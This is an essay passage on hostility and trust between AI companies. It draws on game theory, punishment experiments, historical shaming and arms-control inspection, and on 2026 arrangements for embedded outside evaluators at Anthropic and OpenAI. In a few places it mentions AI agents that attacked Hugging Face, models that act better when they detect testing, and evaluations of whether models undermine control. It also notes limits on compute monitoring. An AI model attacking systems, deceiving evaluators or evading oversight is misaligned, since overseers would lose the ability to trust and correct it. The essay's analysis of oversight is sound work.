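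Competition with China limits how far the American companies could slow down, even if they trusted each other completely. Amodei wrote that pacing among democracies could last only as long as their lead over authoritarian countries, mainly China. By that reasoning, a six-month lead would let the American companies slow down by at most six months in total. Hostile portrayals probably matter most to restraint here, because the limit rests on the belief that a Chinese lead would be dangerous, though there are serious arguments for that belief. Amodei also proposes lengthening the lead through chip controls, which Nvidia opposes.

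White House policy is mixed. Trump said that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the dangers, and on the day of the accord he vowed not to "stifle" the technology. But his administration has also considered making the accord legally binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, which could do more to bring about a binding limit than chief executives apologizing to each other.

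Villain framing looks like a lesser obstacle than these. Madhumita Murgia of the Financial Times gives a larger role to it, or at least to the feud behind it. In *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* (2026), she argues that the deep split between OpenAI and Anthropic led to a race towards ever more powerful models. The split did add a strong competitor, but ending the feud now would not remove that competitor, its shareholders or its Chinese rivals.

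### What the September agreement is worth

On 12 September, Altman and Musk replied to Amodei's essay surprisingly quickly, and both endorsed it by name. They had reasons to discount anything he wrote, and they could have called for a slower pace without mentioning him. Months of insults therefore did not stop the leaders of competing companies from publicly supporting the same aim, which is evidence against the claim that villain framing makes agreement impossible.

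Their support, however, was weak evidence that they would hold back. In the assurance game, even a developer that intends to race does better if its rival holds back (a payoff of 3 instead of 2), so it would announce its agreement as readily as a developer that meant it. Such announcements can still do some good, because employees and critics can hold a company to its public endorsement of pacing.

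The companies also shared a political reason to speak up. Data centres were unpopular, the midterm elections were 51 days away, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a ban on the most advanced AI. Berkowitz suggested that putting safety first in public might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. That would explain why rivals agreed so quickly without changing their opinions of each other. The Hugging Face attack would also explain it, since it gave all of them a better reason to be afraid.

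By December the companies were asking for a law. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) quotes Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen of Axios, who took this to mean that the builders "don't trust themselves, or each other" in an unregulated race. The article also says the companies might just want to block new competitors. If VandeHei and Allen are right, distrust makes a voluntary slowdown harder, because each company expects the others to cheat, but it also gives each company a reason to want a rule that the government enforces on everyone.

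## When condemning a rival helps safety

An accurate accusation against a reckless developer can help safety even if it ruins a relationship, because polite language would mislead the people who have to make decisions. A regulator may inspect the developer no more closely than any other company. An engineer with two job offers may choose the worse employer, and the public may see no need for new rules. A rival may slow down because it wrongly expects the reckless developer to do the same, which is the worst outcome for the rival in the assurance game.

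Condemnation can also deter. In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls before birth. More than 100 Chinese scientists quickly signed a letter condemning the experiment, and a court later sent him to prison. The response showed other scientists what they could face if they did the same. But the scientists who signed the letter objected to a single act that almost everyone in their field already opposed and that could be punished by law. AI researchers have no similar consensus that building more capable models is wrong.

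### The argument over stigma

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller wants to make AI development itself shameful. In *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI*, he argued that campaigners could build this stigma on the wariness of artificial minds that stories from *Frankenstein* to *The Terminator* had already created.

Supporters of condemning rivals say people judge other people much more readily than they judge incentives or competition. Someone who warns that a company is endangering every child on Earth and then speaks warmly of its staff sounds as if he doesn't believe the warning. Supporters add that a decade of friendly conversation between safety researchers and AI companies has not slowed the companies. Critics can't reduce the salaries that help employees ignore their doubts, but they can make the jobs less prestigious and welcome back anyone who leaves and speaks out.

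Many people who share the fear of advanced AI object to condemning its developers. Some would call the work evil without calling the people who do it evil, because people who have been written off have little reason to change their minds gradually. After one such discussion turned to Nazi war criminals, an alignment researcher at OpenAI said it gave him no wish to talk to the people involved. Stigma might also be most likely to drive out the most conscientious employees, which would leave the company with fewer people willing to object to a dangerous release.

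Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI risk, asked for "less vilification of OpenAI" in the full title of *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023). In *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* (2026), he argues that telling people they are enemies does harm even if it is true. People in a conflict can still look for a solution that suits both sides, but they generally stop looking once they become enemies. Each time someone announces that two leaders want to destroy each other, the leaders and their followers expect less from negotiation. Even a speaker who is sure of the hostility can choose how often, how forcefully and where to mention it.

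Critch's public example is a post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. Yudkowsky told the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, that the heads of AI companies would "discard you like used toilet paper" if they could. Critch admits it is hard to judge how much enmity any one statement creates, or whether the benefits of open discussion outweigh it.

Several readers replied that hostility is often one-sided, and that a group is better off knowing if another is already working against it. One reader thought Yudkowsky was giving political leaders that warning. Critch agreed that such warnings can help, but pointed out that Yudkowsky had been attacking Hegseth as well as Amodei, so the effect was closer to setting two camps against each other.

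Another reader used Altman and Amodei as an example. Officials who attend AI summits and researchers who write plans for governing AI assume that these two can work together about as well as ordinary business leaders. If people who know better say nothing, the plans will fail. This is a good reason to describe the feud accurately, but a much weaker reason to guess what either man secretly wants, since an official can plan around the distrust without knowing who deserves it.

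In *How to think about enemies*, Alfour defends treating some organisations as enemies without calling them evil. He means groups with lasting, opposed interests that expect no compromise soon and therefore work against each other. His example is Greenpeace, which he considers an enemy of anyone who wants more nuclear power, even though most of its supporters are nice people. Enemies of this kind still follow rules and can negotiate where their interests overlap. Alfour also thinks that if safety researchers had seen AI companies this way, they would have expected a company racing to build AGI to use their work to make its models more capable.

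A reader objected that Alfour had cited only one source, a letter that more than 600 other organisations had also signed. The reader wanted anyone who damages a real organisation's reputation to cite evidence as carefully as a journalist. Alfour called this a selective demand for rigour, because people can praise an organisation without meeting that standard. He is right that the rule would bias public discussion towards praise. But a false accusation is harder to undo than undeserved praise, and it can start a quarrel between groups that had no reason to quarrel.

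### What punishment does in the laboratory

Economists have tested whether people cooperate more when they can punish those who don't. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, put 112 students into groups of four and gave each of them 20 tokens a round. Every token a player put into a common project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four members, so the contributor lost 0.6 while the other three gained a total of 1.2. Each player earned 20 tokens if everyone kept theirs and 32 if everyone contributed everything. Slowing down in an AI race has a similar structure, since the developer that slows down bears the loss itself while everyone shares the added safety.

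In half of the rounds, players could see what the others had contributed and pay to fine them. Taking 10% of someone's earnings for that round cost one token, and taking all of them cost 30. Players paid to fine others even in sessions where the groups changed every round, which a selfish player would never do. The further someone's contribution fell below the group's average, the more heavily others fined them. In groups that stayed together, 82.5% of players contributed all their tokens in the last round with fines, while 53% contributed nothing in the last round without them.

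Condemnation doesn't usually take money from anyone, so Masclet, Noussair and colleagues (2003), in *Monetary and Non-Monetary Punishment in the Voluntary Contributions Mechanism*, offer a closer parallel. Some of their players could only register disapproval of each contribution, on a scale from 0 to 10, at no cost to either side. This raised contributions about as much as fines did for the first five rounds, and less after that. Nikiforakis (2004), in *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*, let players who had been fined hit back. These were the average contributions, out of 20 tokens:

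| Sanction | Groups | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines (1999) | Fixed | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Fines (1999) | Changing | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Fines (2003) | Fixed | 6.0 | 11.1 |
| Disapproval only (2003) | Fixed | 6.6 | 9.0 |
| Fines with retaliation (2004) | Changing | 3.6 | 3.8 |

The last figure may be too low, because Nikiforakis's averages for his three sessions work out at about 5.0. Even so, retaliation removed most of the benefit. Players retaliated for a quarter of the fines, and the threat of retaliation made people less willing to impose them. Engelmann and Nikiforakis later let players punish and retaliate with few restrictions, and found no evidence that groups' earnings increased over time compared with groups that could not punish.

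The result for disapproval is encouraging, but it comes from unusually favourable conditions. Everyone could see exactly what each player had contributed, and a player who drew disapproval could contribute more in the next round. The players had no way to call each other dishonest or wicked. They also stayed in the same groups, and when the groups changed every round, contributions with disapproval averaged only about 5 tokens. AI developers keep meeting each other too, but they seldom know how much each one has contributed to safety.

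People also punish those who contribute the most. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports results from the same game, played by 1,120 students in 16 places. Players in Muscat most often punished people who had given at least as much as they had, and players in Boston did so least often. Some of this was revenge, since players did it more after being fined themselves. It was also more common in countries with weak rule of law and weak norms of civic cooperation. Average contributions ranged from 29% to 90% of players' tokens across the 16 places. If AI companies behave similarly, a careful developer that criticises the others may get more abuse than a careless one that keeps quiet.

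*Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) was a much larger test, with 7,100 people and 360 versions of the game. In the first set of experiments, fines raised contributions from 73% to 80% of players' tokens but reduced groups' overall earnings, because fines cost both the punisher and the target. The effect on earnings ranged from a 43% gain in some versions to a 44% loss in others. Whether players could talk to each other was more than three times as important as any other factor in predicting that effect, while the size and price of the fine hardly mattered. Andrighetto and colleagues (2016) likewise found that groups that could communicate contributed and earned more, even when their members could retaliate.

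This evidence suggests that public condemnation helps most among companies that also talk to each other privately, and least among companies that only trade insults. The risk of retaliation is also a good reason to leave punishment to someone else, such as a regulator, which a company can't fine in return. John Locke thought that people left punishment to governments partly because offenders resist, which makes punishing them dangerous.

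### When governments shame each other

Campaigners, newspapers and United Nations bodies have condemned abusive governments for decades, with mixed results. *Sticks and Stones* (2008), by the political scientist Emilie Hafner-Burton, covers 145 countries from 1975 to 2000. Governments that were publicly criticized often improved political rights, for example by holding elections, but they seldom stopped killing or torturing people, and some did more of it afterwards. Some leaders could not control their police, while others held the elections their critics wanted and then used violence to avoid losing them.

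An AI company could respond in a similar way. If critics attack it for having no safety policy, it can publish one within weeks while giving its testers less time than before. To notice the change, critics would need to know how long the tests took, which is harder to find out than whether a policy exists.

Campaigners tend to condemn governments whose conduct is already getting worse, so some of the abuses that follow would probably have happened anyway. Condemnation also seems to work better when combined with other kinds of pressure. Amanda Murdie and David Davis found in *Shaming and Blaming* (2012) that condemned governments were more likely to improve when human rights groups were active inside the country and outsiders other than campaigners also pressed them. Employees of an AI company who share the critics' concerns might play the same role as those local groups.

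The effect of criticism also depends on who makes it. At the United Nations, governments regularly review each other's human rights records. Rochelle Terman and Erik Voeten found in *The Relational Politics of Shame* (2018) that governments went easier on their allies in these reviews but accepted an ally's criticism more often than the same criticism from a less friendly country. Amodei might therefore take a complaint about Anthropic's testing more seriously from Hassabis than from Altman, although Altman would be more likely to make it.

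### A treaty that one side secretly broke

Suspicion is most justified when a party is cheating and nobody can check. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons, but gave nobody the right to inspect a laboratory. A government that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. About a year after signing, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, which officially made vaccines and other medicines but secretly researched weapons. It grew to employ tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including plague, anthrax and smallpox.

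In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet army laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed infected meat, which Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and other Western scientists found plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson led a team that traced where the victims had been. The team's paper, *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), showed that most had been in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory.

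American officials publicly raised suspicions about Sverdlovsk in 1980, and they were right. But in 1981 the Reagan administration also accused the Soviet Union of supplying a poison known as "yellow rain" for use in Southeast Asia. Meselson and other scientists found that the yellow spots offered as evidence were largely bee droppings. This doubtful accusation probably made the one about Sverdlovsk easier to dismiss.

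More distrust of the Soviet Union in the 1970s could have helped by leading Western governments to spend more on vaccines and detectors and to have their intelligence agencies look harder. But distrust could not have revealed which buildings were used for weapons, since the same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon. It could not have stopped the work either. President Nixon had renounced American biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty, partly because the United States could rely on nuclear weapons to deter an attack, whether or not the Soviets were honest.

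Soviet scientists were suspicious too, and this helped keep the programme going. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he had believed the United States was secretly doing the same work. He changed his mind after touring American sites in December 1991. If the United States had responded to its own suspicions by restarting its programme, his belief would have been correct.

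Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described its secret work on biological weapons. The American and British governments confronted Gorbachev privately and obtained visits to four sites in January 1991, where Soviet officials obstructed the inspectors and denied everything. Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992, after the Soviet state had fallen, so the accusation alone does not explain his admission.

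Outsiders can't tell from a data centre's appearance whether it is training a forbidden model, just as they can't tell by looking at a vaccine factory whether it is making biological weapons. An employee who can say which model is being trained, on which machines and since when would help an inspector more than years of general suspicion from a rival.

### Competing to look safe

The "race to the top" in safety practices that Anthropic hopes for sometimes happens. Anthropic published its first policy on dangerous capabilities in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. But the British government had asked the leading companies for safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so Anthropic's example was not the only pressure on them.

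This kind of competition also rewards companies for exposing each other's failings, which can be useful. A rival's engineers know where to look for flaws and have a reason to look hard. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, each found faults that customers would probably have missed.

But a developer can earn the same reward with an insult. Suppose customers choose between two developers by comparing how safe they seem. One developer can pull ahead by a point by spending 3 units on testing its own models better, 1 unit on finding and publishing a real flaw in its rival's model, or 0.2 units on an advertisement that calls the rival reckless. Better testing makes the public safer, and so does exposing the flaw if the rival fixes it. The rival regains the lost point once it fixes the flaw, but it has no similar fix for being called reckless, so the advertisement may have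 the longest effect as well as being the cheapest option.

A company that competes in this way moves from criticizing a rival's conduct to villain framing when it stops caring whether the rival improves, and it may even come to prefer that the rival doesn't. Anthropic's comparison of its rivals to tobacco companies would no longer be persuasive if the rivals became as careful as Anthropic says it is. This shift happens most easily when customers can't check safety for themselves, because an accusation with evidence then wins no more customers than one without.

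This competition also leaves some dangers unexposed. Neither company gains by publicising a weakness that both have, so they may say least about their most serious shared failings. A developer that publishes its test results gives its rivals more to attack than one that publishes nothing. Even people who want much harsher treatment of the AI companies acknowledge that most of the pressure could fall on the more open ones.

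### A test for useful criticism

No study has tested a rule for criticising AI companies, but this evidence suggests one. Criticism is most likely to help safety if it is specific enough for others to check, and if the critic states what would fix the problem and accepts the same standard.

The contrast between Sverdlovsk and yellow rain supports the need for checking, as do the experiments, in which players could see what they were punishing. The same experiments support the need for a remedy, because disapproval worked when people could escape it by contributing more. Some of the companies' harshest critics already offer a remedy, saying they would soften if a company let outside evaluators publish without its approval or backed a law that hurt its business. The need for equal treatment has less direct support. It rests on the findings about revenge and on governments' greater willingness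 to listen to allies, which both suggest that people resist criticism they see as an attack.

By this test, Amodei's objection to the terms of OpenAI's Pentagon contract was useful criticism, but his remark about "who they really are" was not. His September essay on pacing did well on equal treatment because he did not exempt Anthropic. So did Sutskever and Brockman's 2017 letter to Musk, which listed their own failings as well as their fears about him.

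Stigma can help safety if it is attached to the work. For example, a campaigner might say that nobody should train more capable models until someone can show they are safe. That names an act and a remedy, and applies the same rule to every company. If a frontier developer said this about a rival, it would not help, because the developer is doing the same work.

The test does exclude some true statements. If a leader is a liar, colleagues and regulators need to know. It is usually best to list the incidents, as Amodei began to do at OpenAI, and let them draw the conclusion. This takes longer than an insult, but it gives the accused specific claims to answer.

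Some critics can't be specific in public. An employee may have signed a confidentiality agreement, and a full description of a security flaw could help an attacker. A vague warning may still be true, but readers can't tell it from a rival's smear, so the employee would do better to take the details to a regulator or an outside evaluator who can check them.

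## What has reduced hostility or made cooperation possible without trust

Even fair, specific criticism seldom makes two sides like each other. Psychologists have tried to reduce hostility by having opponents work together or by having one side make small concessions. Governments have often settled for inspections, which let enemies keep an agreement even if their hostility continues.

### Shared work at a summer camp

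In 1954 the psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues took 22 boys, mostly aged 11, to a summer camp at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma. The boys, who didn't know each other, arrived in two groups that lived apart for about a week. Sherif's team, posing as camp staff, then made the groups compete in a tournament in which only the winners got prizes. The groups, who called themselves the Rattlers and the Eagles, burned each other's flags, raided each other's cabins and traded insults.

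Bringing the groups together for meals and films did not help, because the boys threw food and kept insulting each other. The staff then created problems that neither group could solve alone, and the boys began working together before the insults had stopped. They searched for a fault in the camp's water supply, pooled their money to rent a film and pulled a stalled truck with the rope they had used for tug-of-war. Quarrels resumed after the first tasks, but the hostility faded over several days as the shared work continued. Eagles rose from about 6% of the friends that Rattlers named before the tasks to 36% afterwards, and Rattlers rose from about 8% to 23% of the friends that Eagles named.

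The study had no comparison group, so the boys might have made peace anyway once the tournament was over. The psychologist Michael Billig argued in 1976 that the staff were a third group with power over the other two. Gina Perry, who searched Sherif's papers and interviewed some of the boys for her book *The Lost Boys* (2018), found that the staff had encouraged the hostility. She also described a similar study that Sherif abandoned in 1953, in which he let the boys make friends before splitting them into groups. The staff damaged the boys' belongings, hoping each group would blame the other, but the boys worked out who was responsible and stayed friendly.

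Altman and Amodei had years of contact and a shared task at OpenAI, and they still became enemies. Restoring the water at the camp benefited everyone there, but only a few people could control OpenAI. The joint tests of 2025 were more like restoring the water, because each company could learn about its own models without taking anything from the other.

Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp (2006) combined 515 studies of contact between groups, with more than 250,000 participants. People who had more contact with another group tended to be less prejudiced against it, with an average correlation of −0.21. Contact accounted for only about 4% of the differences in prejudice, but the pattern appeared in 94% of the samples. The correlation was stronger, at about −0.29, when organisers arranged the contact to give both groups equal status, common goals and the support of people in authority.

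Most of these studies didn't assign contact at random, and people who seek out other groups may already be more tolerant. Elizabeth Levy Paluck and colleagues (2019) found only 27 studies that assigned contact at random and measured its effects at least a day later. Most showed some benefit, but none tested whether contact reduced racial or ethnic prejudice in adults over 25. The evidence is therefore weakest for people around the age of those who run AI companies.

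The benefits may also not extend far beyond the shared activity. In Iraq, Salma Mousa (2020) assigned Christian footballers displaced by the Islamic State group to either all-Christian teams or teams that included Muslims. Six months later, those with Muslim teammates were more likely to train with Muslims, but not noticeably more willing to attend a mixed social event. By analogy, a joint test might improve relations between the researchers who ran it without changing what either company's lawyers or sales staff thought of the other company.

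### Musk's change of mind about Anthropic

Contact may have reduced Musk's hostility to Anthropic in 2026. In February he wrote that the company was "evil" and hated Western civilisation. Around the start of May he met some of its senior leaders, and afterwards he said he was impressed and that "nobody set off my evil detector", as Roytburg reported. On 6 May his company SpaceX, which had taken over xAI, leased Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with about 220,000 Nvidia chips.

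Money explains the lease at least as well. SpaceX was about to go public, and an analyst told Roytburg that the lease would bring in $3 billion to $4 billion a year, most of it profit. xAI's chatbot, Grok, had never needed all of Colossus 1. Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth but was growing at a rate of 80-fold a year, and it had been limiting how much its customers could use Claude, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*. The two companies also shared an opponent in Altman, whom Musk was suing, and Ben Pouladian, who researches technology markets, linked the deal to that rivalry.

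The meeting, the lease and the kinder words are consistent with both explanations. Musk may have met Anthropic's leaders only because he already wanted their business, and as a landlord about to sell shares, he had good reason to praise his biggest new tenant. But he could have signed the lease without saying anything about their character. If he still spoke well of Anthropic after the lease ended, the explanations would be easier to tell apart. His public support for Amodei's September essay doesn't show which is right, because he gave it while Anthropic was still expected to pay him billions of dollars a year.

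Musk also seems to have kept some of his distrust. He wrote that SpaceX could take the computing power back if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". SpaceX did not mention this condition in its press release, and it's unclear whether the contract includes it. If it does, Musk has some protection in case he is wrong about the people he had just praised.

Musk did not have to take back the insult before the two companies could do business, and the milder language came with the deal. But rivals can become friendlier and still race just as hard, and this deal was not a step towards restraint. It gave a frontier developer far more computing power, which could help that developer move faster.

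### Concessions in small steps

The psychologist Charles Osgood designed graduated reciprocation in 1962 for Cold War governments that could not wait until they trusted each other. One side begins by announcing that it wants to reduce tension. It then follows these steps:

1. It announces a small concession in advance and invites the other side to respond, without making the concession depend on a response.
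2. It carries out the concession on schedule, in a way the other side can check.
3. If the other side responds, it makes a larger concession. If the other side takes advantage, it retaliates only in proportion.

Throughout, it keeps enough strength to defend itself. Kennedy's speech and his pause in nuclear testing in 1963 followed much of this pattern.

Svenn Lindskold and his colleagues tested parts of the strategy in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly with students who played a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent whose moves the researchers controlled. Players cooperated more when the opponent announced a cooperative move and then made it. Repeated concessions increased trust, and players were less likely to exploit an opponent that could retaliate. The strategy also worked on groups, even though groups are usually more competitive than individuals. But the opponents in these games could not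 be tempted to cheat, and the players risked very little.

Osgood's strategy requires the first side to soften its language somewhat at the start, at least about the concession itself. A government that announces a concession while calling its rival evil gives the rival reason to suspect a trick. Osgood hoped the strategy would lead to even milder language as the steps continued.

Words and small gestures may not persuade a suspicious rival, because a dishonest party can offer them too. The political scientist Andrew Kydd argued in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) that a concession builds trust when an untrustworthy party would lose too much by making it. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 people and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, without asking for anything in return. A government planning to invade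 Western Europe would have wanted to keep those tanks.

The payoffs used earlier for AI developers show why a gesture can require a sacrifice and still not be evidence of honesty. Suppose two developers are racing, which is worth 2 to each, and one can win the other's trust with a gesture that lowers its own payoff by 1. An honest developer then gets mutual restraint, worth 4, and ends up with 3. A dishonest one secretly races while its rival holds back, which is worth 5, and ends up with 4. The dishonest developer gains more from the gesture than the honest one does, so the rival can't use the gesture to tell them apart.

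Admitting outside evaluators is different, because it can make cheating itself less profitable. Suppose that this also costs 1, and that the evaluators would catch secret racing with probability q. The rival would then start racing again, leaving each developer with 2 before the cost of the evaluators. For the dishonest developer, cheating is now worth

2q + 5(1 − q) − 1 = 4 − 3q,

while really holding back is worth 4 − 1 = 3. Cheating therefore pays only if q is below 1/3. If the evaluators would catch cheating half the time, cheating is worth 2.5 and even a dishonest developer does better to hold back. Its rival still can't tell whether it is honest, but now has less need to know. This works only if the evaluators notice the cheating before it gives the developer a lasting lead, so it matters a great deal how much they can see.

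### What the companies did about evaluators

Amodei's September promise to admit outside evaluators fits Osgood's pattern fairly well, though he did not present it that way. The promise was public and did not depend on a response, and Anthropic kept training models, so it gave up little of its ability to compete. Unlike Osgood, Amodei also wanted governments to require rivals to match the concession. Altman promised the same for OpenAI and called it a "great idea", ABC News reported.

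Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had begun work with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) described METR's terms in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*.

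OpenAI followed a month later with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, a pilot involving METR and three other organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Their access was narrower, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The main terms compare like this:

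| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Company laptops, offices and roughly the tools Anthropic's own risk teams use | Selected models, records and tools for each assessment; no internal Slack messages |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone not already approved |
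| Publishing | No veto; Anthropic can remove information in set categories | OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

OpenAI's assessments are also short and specialised. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the company's control over them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own tests for behaviour such as deception. METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thought this arrangement looked much like contract work.

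Altman had promised "employee-like access", but Apollo had to work without the company's messaging system, which most employees can use. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that conversations with staff "help you find your blind spots". Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm it. By early December there were doubts about whether Apollo could reach a definite conclusion, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

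OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for this kind of work, that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors. The reply may be sincere. Anthropic's promise was easier to keep because it had already worked with METR on several reviews over the previous year. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily let in credible outsiders, but concluded that it had not met Altman's commitment.

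Anthropic's concession had some downside for the company. In November METR published a *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed one of its early warning thresholds. A company that wanted only good publicity would not have welcomed that finding. A second METR report, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, led to calls for new regulation. The report may also have pleased investors, since Anthropic's shares went on sale two weeks later.

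The exchange has so far produced a partial response and no lasting change in tone. Altman praised Anthropic in September, but by late November he and Amodei were quarrelling in public again. Under Osgood's approach, Anthropic would next respond with something larger, perhaps on condition that OpenAI gave its evaluators equal access. Someone suspicious at Anthropic could equally conclude that OpenAI had taken credit for a promise it didn't keep.

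### Missiles that inspectors could count

American and Soviet negotiators could reach agreements without resolving their suspicion of each other, because the treaties let each side check the other's compliance. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors visited bases to confirm the number of missiles, watched the missiles being destroyed and could return at short notice. By 1991 the two governments had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

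The hardest case was a factory at Votkinsk in Russia, which still made the SS-25, a permitted missile whose first stage resembled that of the banned SS-20. Up to 30 American inspectors could therefore live near the plant and monitor its gates day and night. They measured what came out and could use X-rays to check inside missile canisters. Soviet inspectors watched a rocket plant in Utah.

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 limited long-range weapons instead of abolishing them, so inspectors also had to count the warheads on a missile. The inspected side could cover the warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing how they were built.

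Neither treaty required either government to speak well of the other. Reagan repeated the Russian proverb "trust, but verify" so often that Gorbachev teased him about it. But inspections can continue only while governments are willing to allow them. The INF inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty had planned. When the United States later accused Russia of building a banned missile, inspectors no longer had the right to check, and the Trump administration withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

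### Why good inspection is hard to accept

Two rivals could usually save money by both having fewer weapons. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that enemies don't agree to this more often because sometimes no inspection can prove compliance without also exposing the inspected side to attack. In those cases, even two governments that would keep the agreement can't make it.

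They found this problem in the arms races between the world wars, in the Cold War and in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. United Nations inspectors in Iraq needed access to security sites because officials might have hidden weapons or documents there. But those sites also protected Saddam Hussein, and American intelligence used the inspections to spy on his security services. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, and their targets included buildings used by those services. Iraqi officials who had called the inspectors spies were partly right, though their government had also lied about its weapons.

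American officials faced the same difficulty during the INF talks. They had demanded inspections almost anywhere at any time, expecting the Soviet Union to refuse. When Soviet negotiators became more willing to accept intrusive inspection in 1987, the Americans backed away from that demand, because Soviet inspectors would have gained the same right to enter American defence plants and intelligence sites.

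On this account, hatred isn't the main obstacle, since showing a bomber factory to an enemy would have been unsafe even if both sides had used friendlier language. Villain framing could still make matters worse, because a side that expects cheating will demand more intrusive inspection, while a side that expects its secrets to be misused will allow less. Covers on warheads helped because they let inspectors check one fact without learning others.

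### What inspectors could check in AI

Computing power is AI's closest equivalent to missiles, because training a frontier model takes huge buildings full of scarce chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that developers notify regulators of large training runs, and that auditors of big data centres receive anonymised reports of how the chips are used. Auditors could also send mathematical puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that didn't solve its puzzle in time might be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor would learn only whether the chip was in use, so the puzzle would protect secrets much as the covers did.

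That method would be a poor check on some of the restraint now under discussion, because a busy chip may be either training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Belfield also assumes that the best models will keep needing enormous training runs. He says his proposals would be much less compelling if developers could spread a run across many sites or get the same result from better algorithms. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, May 2025) still listed as an open research question how governments could monitor known computing power. No known agreement yet allows inspectors to check a rival's data centres in this way.

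Tests of finished models exist but are limited. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days to run a few of its own tests, and relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to its questions and on 212 benchmark scores the company supplied. Anthropic could also edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. Such a test can help show what a model can do, but not whether the developer trained the model more slowly than it could have, or waited before using it to build the next one.

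Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before release also come too late. The agents that attacked Hugging Face misbehaved much earlier in development. A model may also notice that someone is testing it and behave better. Evaluators on site can look at training records and at how staff respond to warnings. They could check a promise such as Anthropic's 14-day wait by comparing the date a model was ready with the date it first helped build its successor.

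These evaluators are now at work in both companies, but they have few clear promises to check. By contrast, the INF Treaty set the permitted number of missiles at zero. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of auditing AI companies puts "the cart before the horse", because the companies don't make standard safety claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. She notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety, but evaluators had no agreed pace to check this against.

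Secrecy already limits what the evaluators can publish. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could "accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its overall conclusions and describe how the removals affected them. This is a milder form of Coe and Vaynman's problem, because the details that would best convince OpenAI are also among those that would most help it compete.

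OpenAI's managers therefore have to rely on METR's account of what it saw. They may find that easier than relying on Amodei's, especially as METR also works inside OpenAI. METR is funded by donations and has carried out pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. But *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

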